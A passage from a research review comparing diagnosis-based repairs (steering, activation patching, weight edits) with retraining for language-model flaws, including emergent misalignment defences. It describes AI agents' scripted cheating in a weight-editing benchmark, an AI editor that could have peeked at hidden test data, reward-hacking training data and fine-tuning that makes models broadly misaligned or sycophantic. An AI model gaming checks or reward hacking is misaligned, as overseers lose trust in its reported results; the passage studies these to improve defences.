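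Repairing the model before training it had the clearest advantage on the compound damage. After the editor's repair, 25 steps of LoRA brought the average to 85.94%. LoRA alone reached 82.92% after 500 steps, even though it could also train the attention weights. Nearly four-fifths of the gap between the two methods at 500 steps came from Pythia, and they were level on Qwen.

The results were very different when the researchers produced flaws by ordinary means. They fine-tuned four of the models on unrelated material, with too high a learning rate, or with wrong answers. They also simulated low-precision storage by rounding the weights. The table gives average Test A accuracy, which was about 72% before any of these changes.

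| Cause of the flaw | Unrepaired | Scripted repair | LoRA alone | Scripted repair then LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on unrelated material | 34.9 | 35.5 | 74.6 | 72.9 |
| Learning rate too high | 60.2 | 60.8 | 76.8 | 75.7 |
| Training on wrong answers | 50.8 | 50.8 | 71.9 | 67.1 |
| Rounded weights | 37.1 | 38.3 | 57.8 | 62.9 |

For the three flaws caused by training, the scripted repair did almost nothing, and LoRA did slightly better without it. Unlike the damage planted by hand, these flaws apparently gave the tools no compact target. The editor made some progress on rounded weights in Pythia, scoring 48.44% over two seeds, compared with 39.06% for the script. Applying LoRA after the editor raised the score to 72.66%, compared with 55.47% for LoRA alone.

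Finally, the researchers applied projections to three models with no planted flaw, using 24 everyday questions in four wordings each. An automatic rule set the strength of each edit and could set it to zero. Averaged over three runs, the number of correct answers out of 96 went from 45 to about 46 for Qwen, from 29 to between 28 and 29 for SmolLM2, and from 10 to 6 for Pythia.

### Limits of the study

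The paper is a preprint that tests very small models on a narrow task. The researchers designed the main damage around the answers to that task, which makes it an unusually direct obstruction. Removing this damage may be much easier than correcting a flaw that is mixed up with useful behaviour.

The three seeds provide little statistical evidence. With the test that Bolla and colleagues used, three pairs of results can never give a p-value below 0.25, so even the gap between 65.62% and 0% on Pythia is not statistically significant. The ties are also uncertain, since so small a sample could easily miss a modest difference. The preprint is also inconsistent about Qwen. It lists complete records for all five models, but elsewhere describes some of Qwen's comparison results as lacking the records needed for inclusion.

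The methods' budgets matched only partly. Black-box search and the editor had the same limit of five scored edits, but the limit did not cover the editor's inspections of the model or the calculations behind them. LoRA used 32 labelled training examples in addition to the validation questions, while the editor had eight sample prompts without answers. The records also don't include the name of the language model that served as the editor, so nobody can repeat the sessions exactly.

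To keep the editor blind, the researchers told it not to read the source code or the hidden data, but they did not verify that the computer would have stopped it. The setup information named the type of damage, which could reveal how many columns were involved. The editor could also have run the final test and then proposed another edit, though Bolla and colleagues found no sign that it did.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models as weight editors under stricter conditions. It isolated each agent from the rest of the computer, counted every permitted run of the damaged network and blocked attempts to train it. In a trial with 29 scripted ways of cheating, the audit flagged 28 and the isolation blocked the other. A 10% loss on other tasks reduced a repair's score by 20%. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404 out of 1 on 13 repair tasks, and GPT-6.1-sol averaged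 0.571 on the nine it attempted. Both figures are lower bounds, because runs that the audit flagged scored zero until someone reviewed them. When the task was to repair a language model, no agent's repair came close to one obtained by gradient-based fitting.

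## Repairing errors that arose in ordinary training

Researchers have also tried to diagnose and repair natural flaws: missed medical emergencies, the 9.11 error, insecure computer code, toxic text, and wrong answers to reworded mathematics problems. Of the five studies compared here, only the one on toxic text reports results for blind retraining, so the other four can't show whether a diagnosis beats it. They still show how often a convincing diagnosis leads to a working repair.

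### Information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether information inside a language model could help correct its mistakes in medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200, of which 132 described a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. The other 200 were anonymised messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and only 12 of these described a hazard. The model had to identify any hazard in each case and recommend what to do about it. A program then searched each answer for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

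Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, caught 65 of the 144 hazards, a sensitivity of 45.1%. It also raised 40 false alarms on the 256 harmless cases. The researchers then trained probes to predict the physicians' verdicts from Qwen's activations. The best probe, at layer 23, had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing would give 50%. Basu and colleagues call the 53-point difference between the probe's AUROC and the model's sensitivity a knowledge-action gap.

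The two percentages measure different things, however. Sensitivity covers only the hazards, and it depends on how readily the model flags a case as hazardous. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the probe was right in 96% of cases and Qwen in 70% (it correctly classified 65 hazards and 216 harmless cases out of 400 cases in total), a gap of 26 points.

The scoring program also missed some of Qwen's warnings. Qwen often gave advice in the third person, for example by telling the care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider, and the program did not count this. A refined version of the program counted 39 missed hazards instead of 79, for a sensitivity of 73%, so about half of the recorded misses had apparently contained a warning.

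The probe may have learned something other than medical danger. Most of the hazards came from the physician's cases, and most of the harmless cases came from real messages. A rule that labelled every physician-written case a hazard and every real message harmless would be right 320 times out of 400, more often than Qwen was. A probe that detected only writing style would therefore appear to detect medical danger. Basu and colleagues report the probe's score only for the two sets combined. Even at the lowest layer, where the model has done very little processing, the AUROC was 96.4%, which suggests that word choice was enough to separate most of the cases.

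Even a sound probe wouldn't show that the model's later layers could use the same information, so the researchers also had to intervene.

### Steering the triage models

Basu and colleagues tried to correct the missed hazards by steering two models, Qwen and Steerling-8B. Steerling-8B passes its calculations through 33,732 named concepts that an operator can turn up or down. The table shows their main results. The Steerling figures cover only the physician's cases.

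| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features at layer 14 | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, α = 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, α = 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
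| Qwen, random direction at layer 23, α = 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at layer 23, α = 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, α = 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

For Steerling, the researchers chose the 20 concepts most closely associated with detecting each kind of hazard and tried five settings. The best setting switched those concepts off, which should have made detection worse if the concepts were helping. Using random concepts worked about as well (p = 0.84). Basu and colleagues note that 99.92% of the concept activations were below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chosen concepts had almost the same average activation in detected hazards as in missed ones (0.053 and 0.051), so the intervention had little to correct.

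Chance could explain most of the changes in Steerling's answers. The model picked its words partly at random, and at baseline it caught 36% of the physician's hazards. If it had answered every case afresh with a 36% chance of success, it would have corrected about 30 of its 85 misses and missed about 30 of the 47 hazards it had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and introduced 29 new ones. Basu and colleagues don't report a second run of the unmodified model, which would have tested this.

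The autoencoder result is hard to interpret for a different reason. No ready-made autoencoder existed for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the researchers trained their own on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, which is very little text for this purpose. The autoencoder was meant to describe each activation with a few readable features, but on average 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, compared with 50 in the one Sandoval used for the 9.11 error.

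Basu and colleagues found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the 20 strongest to their average level in detected hazards. This changed no detections, even at double that level. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But passing activations through an imperfect autoencoder usually disturbs a model at least slightly, so a result of exactly zero could also mean that the edit was too weak or that the code did not apply it properly. The result is weak evidence of what a well-trained autoencoder could do.

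Steering with a direction worked better. The researchers took Qwen's average activations over the hazards it had detected and subtracted the average over those it had missed. They describe the interventions at layers 22 and 23 as separate methods, but both add this kind of direction to the activations. At layer 23 and the highest strength, Qwen's sensitivity rose to

(65 + 19 − 4) / 144 = 80 / 144 = 55.6%,

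a gain of about 10 percentage points. Random directions are a form of sham diagnosis, and at α = 5 they lost six detections overall while the real direction gained ten. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at α = 10, but the comparison at α = 5 suggests that the real direction contained some useful information.

Even so, 55.6% is probably too optimistic. Basu and colleagues calculated the direction from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it, and α = 10 was the best of five strengths on those cases. A held-out test could have given a smaller gain. Some of the 19 corrections may also have changed only the wording, because steering could have made Qwen more likely to use phrases that the scoring program recognised. They argue that the program's flaws affected steered and unsteered answers equally, which is true only if steering had no such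 effect.

The reported steering results also leave out the 256 harmless cases. Steering that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would correct every miss and lose no correct detections. Hazards appeared in 6% of the real messages, so a gain of 10 percentage points in sensitivity would catch about six more hazards per 1,000 messages. If steering also raised the false alarm rate by 5 points, it would cause 47 more false alarms.

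Basu and colleagues also tried a safety-focused prompt on Steerling. They did not retrain either model, but they list retraining as a possible next step. They also suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person, which would use the model's internal information without changing its answers.

### Insecure code and the search for one faulty layer

*The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026), based on a preprint written with colleagues, describes a similar gap in programming. Language models often write code with well-known security holes, such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker's text run as a database command. When asked afterwards whether the code is vulnerable, the same model often names the hole and writes a correct fix.

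According to Sandoval, the model represents the security risk from its early layers onwards, but this has no effect until the final layer, where pressure to produce fluent, correctly formatted code outweighs it. The team made a separate steering vector for each type of vulnerability to strengthen the security signal in that layer. In the best case, insecure code fell by 74% with almost no extra computation, and Sandoval says that general code quality held up. Sandoval gives no figures for a retrained model.

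Sandoval argues that training on more secure code is "aimed at the wrong target" because the model already knows about security. But retraining can also strengthen the connection between that knowledge and the code the model writes. If the model can recognise a vulnerability, a small amount of training might be enough.

A model may also recognise a vulnerability in finished code but not always be able to avoid it when writing code. *SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, distinguishes programs where the model never applies a security practice from programs where it applies the practice but still leaves a vulnerability. In one example, the code followed general rules for checking inputs and encoding outputs but was still exploitable. The survey concludes that successful interventions work by attaching known principles to the right places in the code. A vector that strengthens security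 in general might not do this.

Steering at the final layer also raises a question about what the diagnosis contributes. The model multiplies its last activations, h, by a table U to get a score for each possible next token. If the vector v goes in at that point, and we ignore a rescaling step, the new scores are

U(h + αv) = Uh + αUv.

The term αUv is the same for every program, so the vector raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others by fixed amounts. A blind team could try something similar without studying the network, by raising the scores of safe function names and lowering those of unsafe ones. An experiment could include this as another arm.

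Other studies locate the security information elsewhere. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that steering at layers 13 to 15 strongly affected whether the model wrote secure or insecure code. In *DeepGuard*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used probes and report that signs of vulnerability can be spread across layers and become harder to detect near the output. They used this diagnosis to guide retraining, drawing on information from several layers, and increased the rate of secure, working code by an average of 11.9% over strong baselines.

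Researchers also differ on whether each vulnerability needs its own vector. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) studied the misuse of cryptographic software and improved security in five models using only one direction per model. The findings could all be correct, since these studies used different models and vulnerabilities, but together they make it unlikely that insecure code has one cause in one layer across all models.

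*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) compared two directions for steering a model: the one a trained probe uses to detect insecure code, and the difference between the average activations for safe and vulnerable code. The difference of averages steered better for every type of vulnerability tested. This is further evidence that reading information from a network and changing its behaviour are separate problems.

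*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) gives an idea of what retraining can achieve on this flaw. It compares several methods on a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, including task vectors and two earlier training methods, SVEN and SafeCoder. A task vector is the change fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, which researchers can scale and add to a model. The table gives the percentage of programs that both worked and were secure.

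| Method | Main vulnerability types | Unseen vulnerability types |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 66.5 | 73.3 |
| SVEN | 75.8 | 74.7 |
| SafeCoder | 77.9 | 73.0 |
| DeepGuard | 80.5 | 70.3 |
| Task-vector method | 90.4 | 91.7 |

SVEN, SafeCoder and DeepGuard improved the model by 9 to 14 points on the main vulnerability types but barely helped, or did slight harm, on unseen types. The task-vector method did much better on both, though these figures come from its own developers and cover only one model. The result of comparing steering with retraining could therefore depend heavily on which retraining method the blind team used. Vectors made for individual vulnerabilities would also need testing on types that no vector was made for.

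### Copying from a run that worked

The model in Sandoval's study of the 9.11 error gets the comparison right when the prompt ends with "Answer:" but wrong when the prompt uses the letters Q and A. To repair the error, Sandoval saved the output of layer 10's attention heads during a successful run and substituted it during a failing one. The model then answered correctly in all 1,000 trials. The reverse substitution made it answer wrongly every time.

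The location seemed very specific. Copying the attention output at layer 9 or 11 did not work, and copying whole layers produced gibberish. Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered from 0. Copying any eight of the even-numbered heads was enough, but copying only seven of them, or all 16 odd-numbered heads, had no effect. Sandoval also tried steering eight neurons that seemed to be involved in the error, without success.

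However, the 1,000 trials are much weaker evidence than they appear. Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, which makes it always choose the most probable next token, so repeating the same question repeats the same calculation. The reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% therefore shows that the result is repeatable for one question, not that the repair would work on others. The paper also reports a 95% error rate for the official chat format at the same setting, which is odd because identical runs should nearly always give identical answers.

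Sandoval tested five pairs of numbers. In the Q and A format, the model was wrong only on 9.8 and 9.11 and on 10.9 and 10.11. The repair worked every time on the first pair and never on the second. Sandoval writes that the repair succeeds whenever the error appears, and puts this at 80% of the pairs, but it worked on only one of the two pairs that needed it. Sandoval suggests that the model may split two-digit numbers into tokens differently. A diagnosis of how the model compares decimals should cover more than one comparison.

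The transplant would also be an awkward repair to use, because to answer a new question, someone would first have to run the model on a prompt format that works, and they would then already have the right answer. The experiment is better evidence about where the error can be interrupted than about how to remove it.

Another team had already reduced the same error in a different way. Sandoval reports that the makers of Monitor, a tool for inspecting models, traced the error to neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Suppressing these neurons reduced the error rate by 21%. Both diagnoses could be partly right, so an experimenter who gave a repair team only one might be withholding part of the explanation.

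The study had no retraining arm, but Sandoval's appendix gives some evidence of what ordinary training can do. In two small Gemma models, the versions trained to follow instructions made the error 10% and 5% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the versions without that training. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from 95% to 100% with instruction training. These figures are rough, since the paper reports ten runs per model, which could not produce a rate of 85%. They suggest that training can remove the error without a diagnosis, but that general training can also leave it in place.

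Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, copied activations between runs on a larger set of problems. They took 677 school mathematics problems and changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". The right answers stayed the same, but the models solved the original version and failed the new one for between 28.8% and 45.1% of the problems.

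For 60 of these failures in each model, the researchers used activation patching, copying activations from the original problem into the run on the reworded problem, one layer at a time. If copying at some layer restored the right answer, they took this as a sign that the failure was localised. They then tried general repairs, including steering with the average difference between the activations for original and reworded problems, and fine-tuning only the layers that the diagnosis had identified.

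| Model | Failures recovered by patching | Failures recovered by steering | Failures recovered by fine-tuning chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 43 of 60 | 27 of 222 (12.2%) | 25 of 222 (11.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 60 | 14 of 195 (7.2%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 60 | 16 of 305 (5.2%) | 15 of 305 (4.9%) |

Han and colleagues call the failures localised in Llama-3, distributed in Mistral and entangled in Qwen, where attention seemed to matter less than the other main part of each layer. They had predicted that localised failures would be the easiest to repair, and Llama-3 did have the highest recovery rate. Its lead over Mistral is larger than chance would normally produce, but its lead over Qwen could plausibly be due to chance. With only one model in each category, some other difference between the models could also explain the result.

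Even in Llama-3, patching recovered 72% of the failures, while the general repairs recovered only about 12%. Patching gives each failing run activations from a successful run on the same problem, and those activations may already contain much of the answer. A steering vector must apply the same average correction to every problem. High recovery from patching is therefore a poor guide to how well a general repair will work.

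Some of the recovered answers may not have depended on the diagnosis. In a separate test, Han and colleagues switched off one component at a time. In Qwen, where patching had recovered nothing, switching off part of at least one layer restored the right answer in 29 of the 60 failures. In many of these cases, the model may have scored the right and wrong answers so closely that almost any disturbance could change its choice. The study did not include a random steering direction or fine-tuning on randomly chosen layers as a control, either of which would have shown how many failures an untargeted change can recover.

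It also had no blind retraining arm. A blind team could have fine-tuned the whole model on reworded problems, or converted phrases such as "5 dollars" back to "$5" before giving them to the model. The conversion wouldn't require diagnosing the internals or changing the weights, though it wouldn't help with changed names.

### Retraining one block at a time

*IRepair* is the only one of the five studies with results for blind retraining. Its researchers tried to make three older models, two from the GPT-2 family and GPT-Neo, produce less toxic text. None of the three had been further trained as a chatbot.

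The method repeats a small diagnosis at every training step:

1. Take a batch of toxic text and calculate how sensitive the model's predictions on it are to small changes in each block of weights (a block is one layer of the model).
2. Choose the most sensitive block.
3. Train only that block on harmless continuations of the same prompts, and leave the others unchanged.
4. Move on to the next batch and choose again.

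One version of the method adds a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The researchers compared it with training every layer on harmless text, with and without the same penalty, and with DPO on pairs of harmless and toxic text. The table gives averages over the three models. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
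| No repair | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Training on harmless text | 27.8 | 22.3 |
| Training on harmless text with KL penalty | 19.0 | 19.8 |
| DPO | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair with KL penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 |
| IRepair with KL penalty, one block fixed in advance | 28.0 | 18.9 |
| IRepair with KL penalty, least sensitive block each time | 43.4 | 19.3 |

The 43.6% advantage over DPO mentioned earlier is a relative difference. IRepair with the penalty cut toxicity by 88.7%, about 1.44 times DPO's reduction of 61.8%. The claim of 46% less disruption compares the increases in perplexity, which were 11% with IRepair and 20.3% with DPO.

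Training the least sensitive block served as a sham diagnosis. It left toxicity almost unchanged, so the choice of block mattered. But this control was likely to do badly, because the least sensitive block is the one where training has the least effect on toxic text. Training a random block at each step would be a fairer test of how much the diagnosis adds.

Choosing the most sensitive block once, before training, was much less effective than choosing again at every step. With the KL penalty, the fixed choice worked well only in the larger GPT-2 model, where toxicity fell to 4.3. In that model, the most sensitive block was 28% more sensitive than the next one. In the other two models, the difference was only 8% and 6.5%, and the fixed choice barely reduced toxicity. A team that relied on a single diagnosis made in advance might have wrongly concluded from those two models that targeting doesn't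 work.

The blind arms used unequal amounts of computation. IRepair with the KL penalty used 2.4 to 3.4 times as much as DPO, mainly because it needed more training steps and an extra calculation to choose each block. DPO training ended when performance on the validation data stopped improving, so more training might not have helped, but the team could have used the extra computation to try other settings.

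Blind retraining might have done much better with different settings. Training on harmless text with the KL penalty, a blind method, reduced toxicity to 5.2 in the larger GPT-2 model, close to IRepair's 4.7, but left it at 37.9 in GPT-Neo. The poor result on GPT-Neo could reflect an unsuitable setting or an unlucky run. The researchers tuned each method's learning rate on a development set, but they list one final rate per method, not one per model, and they used a single random seed. They also didn't test LoRA, so we don't know whether training fewer parameters would alone have preserved more of the models' general ability.

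### What the missing retraining arms leave unknown

| Flaw | Best repair reported | Control for the diagnosis | Blind retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed medical hazards | Sensitivity raised from 45% to 56% | Random concepts, features and directions | None |
| The 9.11 error | One of two faulty number pairs fixed | Other layers and attention heads | None |
| Insecure code | Up to 74% less insecure code | None reported in Sandoval's account | None reported in Sandoval's account |
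| Toxic text | Toxicity reduced by 89% | Least sensitive block | Three versions |
| Reworded problems | 12% of failures recovered | None for the repairs | None |

These percentages can't be used to rank the methods, because the flaws differ in difficulty. Without a retraining arm, nobody can tell whether recovering 12% of the failures on reworded problems is a poor result or close to the best possible. Likewise, the 74% reduction in insecure code would look less impressive if a short LoRA run achieved 90%. Three kinds of steering did badly on medical triage, but retraining on the same few hundred cases might have done badly too.

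A flaw can also look localised in one test and distributed in another. A probe shows where information is readable, and in the triage study it was readable at every layer of Qwen, with an AUROC above 95%. Patching shows where information from a successful run can change the answer. IRepair's calculation shows where a small change to the weights would have the most effect, and that location moved during training. IRepair's measure is the most directly relevant for choosing which weights to train, while a patching result is more useful to a team that plans to change activations.

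The results from Llama-3 and the larger GPT-2 model fit the idea that a fix confined to a few layers works best on a localised flaw. But localised flaws might be easier to repair by any method. If blind retraining also recovered twice as many failures in Llama-3 as in Mistral, the diagnosis would help predict how hard a repair will be, but it would not be a reason to choose a mechanistic repair.

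Evidence that a model has unused knowledge doesn't favour steering over retraining either. If the knowledge is there, both methods should need only a few examples to connect it to the model's answers. The experimenter could test this by giving each method 10, 50 and then 300 examples. If the knowledge is missing, or the probe detected only a difference in style, steering should stop improving early, while retraining might keep improving as the examples teach the model something new.

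The triage study could add a retraining arm with little extra work, because physicians have already labelled the cases. The experimenter would divide the 400 cases into five groups of 80. In each round, one team would use 320 cases to find a steering direction, while another used the same 320 to train a LoRA adapter. The teams would choose the steering strength and learning rate without seeing the other 80. The scorer would then compare the two repairs at the same false-alarm rate, using physicians or a better program to read the answers, and report results for the real patient messages separately. Those messages contain only 12 hazards, so the study would first need many more.

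## Preventing emergent misalignment: steering against data and prompts

Most of the studies of natural flaws had no retraining arm. Researchers working on emergent misalignment have tested steering, extra training data and changed prompts on the same models, but most of their experiments concern prevention. They fine-tune a sound model on narrow bad data and apply a defence during that training. A repair team, by contrast, gets a model that already has the flaw, and may not know what caused it.

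Prevention matters in practice because some developers let customers fine-tune models on their own data. A customer's dataset could make a model broadly harmful, by accident or on purpose, so the developer wants a defence that it can apply to every training run without spoiling the results. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., ICML 2026) makes the broadest comparison of such defences.

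### How the defences work

Preventive steering comes from earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. To find a vector for "evil", a researcher asks the sound model a set of questions twice, once with a system prompt that tells it to be evil and once with a prompt that tells it to be helpful. Another model judges the answers, and the researcher keeps only the questions where both prompts had the intended effect. At a chosen layer, the vector is

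v = (average of h over the evil answers) − (average of h over the helpful answers),

where h is the list of activations. The researcher steers the model with h + αv at that layer during fine-tuning, and stops when training ends.

Steering a model towards evil during fine-tuning can protect it, because the steering supplies some of the shift that the weights would otherwise learn. Suppose the model can imitate the bad data most easily when its activations lie 4 units further along v. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce those 4 units. If steering supplies 3 units, the weights have to learn only 1. If it supplies 5, the weights learn to push 1 unit the other way. Once the researcher turns steering off, only the learned part remains. Real networks don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the aim is the same.

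Inoculation prompting applies the same reasoning through a prompt. Kaczér and colleagues trained with the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant" and removed it afterwards.

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. Training then minimises

loss = prediction loss on the new data + λ × KL divergence from the original model,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With LoRA, the researcher can get the original model's outputs by switching the adapter off, so there is no need to store a second model. The penalty resists harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Kaczér and colleagues also tried a penalty on changes in the activations, which had almost no effect on misalignment.

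For interleaving, they added randomly chosen harmless conversations to the bad data. The main tests used 5% extra data, or about 270 conversations for 5,400 bad examples. They also developed a selective version, which favours answers that become less probable when a model is misaligned. Each candidate gets the score

s = (L_misaligned − L_original) / (L_original + ε),

where L is the average negative log-probability of each token in the answer. L_misaligned is an average over several models that the researchers had misaligned on purpose, using bad datasets other than the one under test. The small constant ε keeps answers with an unusually low L_original from dominating the ranking. Perplexity is an exponential function of L, so this is a way of choosing examples by the perplexity gap between aligned and misaligned models. If L is 1.0 for the original model and 1.5 for the misaligned ones,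 the answer scores about 0.5. With values of 2.0 and 2.1, it scores about 0.05.

Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, and training on them made the models' answers to general questions less coherent. So the researchers discarded answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning. "Selected interleaving" below means the version with this filter.

### Kaczér and colleagues' results

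The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four bad datasets: insecure code, and subtly harmful advice on law, medicine and security. They judged each defence by four criteria:

- how much broad misalignment it prevented
- whether the model could still learn the narrow behaviour in the bad data
- whether the model could still learn harmless tasks
- whether its answers stayed coherent.

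They measured broad misalignment with the eight standard questions, each in three formats. The table gives percentages for the smaller model, averaged over the four datasets.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | Narrow misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
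| Random interleaving | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

Preventive steering cut broad misalignment by an average of 96.6% across the four datasets, and selected interleaving cut it by an average of 94.3%. Each figure in the main tables comes from a single training run, so a difference this small could easily reverse in another run. Steering's advantage in coherence was much larger.

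Kaczér and colleagues treat a high figure in the last column as a success, because it means the defence let the model learn what the data taught. Someone repairing a model that writes insecure code would see it as a failure. By the researchers' standard, steering did worse than interleaving. Steering barely affected insecure code, but it reduced harmful legal advice from 22.7% to 3.9% of answers to legal questions. In the 32-billion-parameter model, harmful medical advice fell from 64.3% to 3.2%.

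The results also depended on the steering strength, α. These results used α = 5, the strongest of five settings. On medical advice, α = 1 reduced broad misalignment in the smaller model from 19.8% to 2.5% without reducing the narrow behaviour. On insecure code, the same setting left 0.7% of answers misaligned but made 55.1% incoherent. An answer had to be reasonably coherent to count as misaligned, so a defence could lower the measured misalignment by making answers incoherent.

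#### What did the selection add?

Selecting data by perplexity gap may have contributed less than the headline result suggests. Before the researchers filtered out refusals, interleaving the selected data left 2.3% broad misalignment in the smaller model, about the same as the 2.2% for randomly chosen data. In the larger model, it left 11.3%, compared with 5.2% for random data. Filtering lowered the figures for selected data to 1.0% in the smaller model and 4.5% in the larger one. The researchers did not filter the randomly chosen data, so most of the benefit could have come from removing refusals.

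Selection improved coherence more when the researchers added more data. With 50% extra data, the smaller model gave incoherent answers 26.4% of the time after random interleaving and 13.4% after selected interleaving. But the rate was 13.3% when the original model wrote its own answers to randomly chosen prompts. All three methods kept broad misalignment below 0.5%. A developer could therefore get most of the improvement without training any misaligned models for comparison.

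#### Harmless tasks and reinforcement learning

The KL penalty's drawback was clearest on one harmless task, which redefined arithmetic symbols so that, for example, a plus sign meant multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38% on the three versions with changed symbols, but with the penalty the model learned none of them. The other defences did little harm, because they did not require the model to stay so close to its original outputs.

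Preventive steering unexpectedly improved accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 48.9% with steering and 40.7% without it. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the steering vector may have reduced overfitting, but they don't know why it helped.

Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones. The researchers trained a smaller Qwen model on school mathematics problems. Accuracy on new problems, averaged over three runs, was as follows:

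| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 66.33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90.66 |
| With preventive steering, α = 1 | 66.00 |
| With preventive steering, α = 5 | 38.33 |
| With KL penalty | 87.66 |
| With inoculation prompting | 91.00 |
| With 5% random interleaving | 91.30 |

A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and steering made those answers worse. Ordinary fine-tuning uses answers that someone else has already written. The size of this test is unclear, since the paper's tables give 100 problems and its appendix text gives 1,319. Because the training data contained no misbehaviour, the experiment measured how much steering harmed reinforcement learning but not how much misalignment it would prevent there.

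#### Costs and tuning

The defences needed little extra compute. Inoculation and the KL penalty added very little to training, and computing the steering vector took less than one GPU-hour. Interleaving 5% more data added about 5% to training compute. For selected interleaving, Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates would take about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for 100 fine-tuning runs. This estimate leaves out training the three misaligned models, which at the same rate would take another 2.4 GPU-hours. That is a small addition across 100 runs, but for a developer doing only one run, selection would take about four times as much compute as fine-tuning.

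The researchers tuned the methods less evenly, trying five strengths of steering and five of the KL penalty on the same four datasets but only one inoculation prompt. That prompt worked much better in the larger model, where broad misalignment fell from 30.3% to 4.5%, so its weak result in the smaller model may be little evidence about inoculation in general. The paper also averages its results over the three question formats, so it doesn't separately report how the models behaved on prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that such prompts can bring misalignment back after interleaving or inoculation.

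### Steering and inoculation head to head

Another team compared preventive steering with inoculation prompting in 2026 and tested separately for misbehaviour that returns with a cue. They used four kinds of training data, and averaged their main results over three runs:

- divisor problems that taught a small Gemma model to agree with users
- 6,000 trivia questions with obviously false answers, for Qwen3-32B
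- about 1,000 examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score a task, for a Mistral model
- mathematics answers in two or three languages, where the aim was to stop the Mistral model from picking up one of them.

In the trivia and reward-hacking experiments, both methods eliminated the misalignment that the test could detect. On the divisor problems, steering left less sycophancy than inoculation without reducing the model's mathematical ability. That result depended on the prompts used to build the vector. A vector built from prompts similar to the training task suppressed sycophancy almost completely, but one built from unrelated prompts did worse than inoculation.

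The researchers then restored the inoculation prompt and tested the models again. Steered models misbehaved less than inoculated ones in every setting except reward hacking, where the two differed little. This test favours steering, because the inoculated models had seen that prompt throughout training and the steered models had not. To balance it, the researchers also tried the system prompts they had used to build the "evil" vector. On average, the steered models were still less misaligned. Adding the vector to the activations was a less useful test, because it produced little misalignment even in undefended models.

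In the language experiments, vectors had a practical advantage over prompts. When the training data contained three languages, subtracting the Spanish vector made the model learn much more Spanish, whereas a prompt telling it never to speak Spanish made it learn less. The researchers could also combine vectors to suppress one language and encourage another. But subtracting the "evil" vector did not increase misalignment in the trivia experiment, so subtracting a vector does not strengthen every trait.

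A reader of the comparison objected that its results on emergent misalignment rested on only eight questions. Without any defence, the misalignment rate was 2.6% after training on false trivia and 1.4% after training on reward hacking. The 1.4% average could come from a single question that the model answers badly 11% of the time, with no bad answers to the other seven. These rates are too low for the two experiments to show which method prevents emergent misalignment better.

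Another reader pointed out that inoculation doesn't intervene on the activations, so researchers can use them afterwards as an independent check on the model. Steering changes the activations during training, which could make a later check based on the same direction less trustworthy. A behavioural test wouldn't reveal this advantage of inoculation.

### Finding the features, then retraining anyway

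Researchers at OpenAI carried out the most thorough diagnosis of emergent misalignment and also tried retraining the same model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They looked for the cause in four steps:

1. Record how active each feature was on 44 test prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
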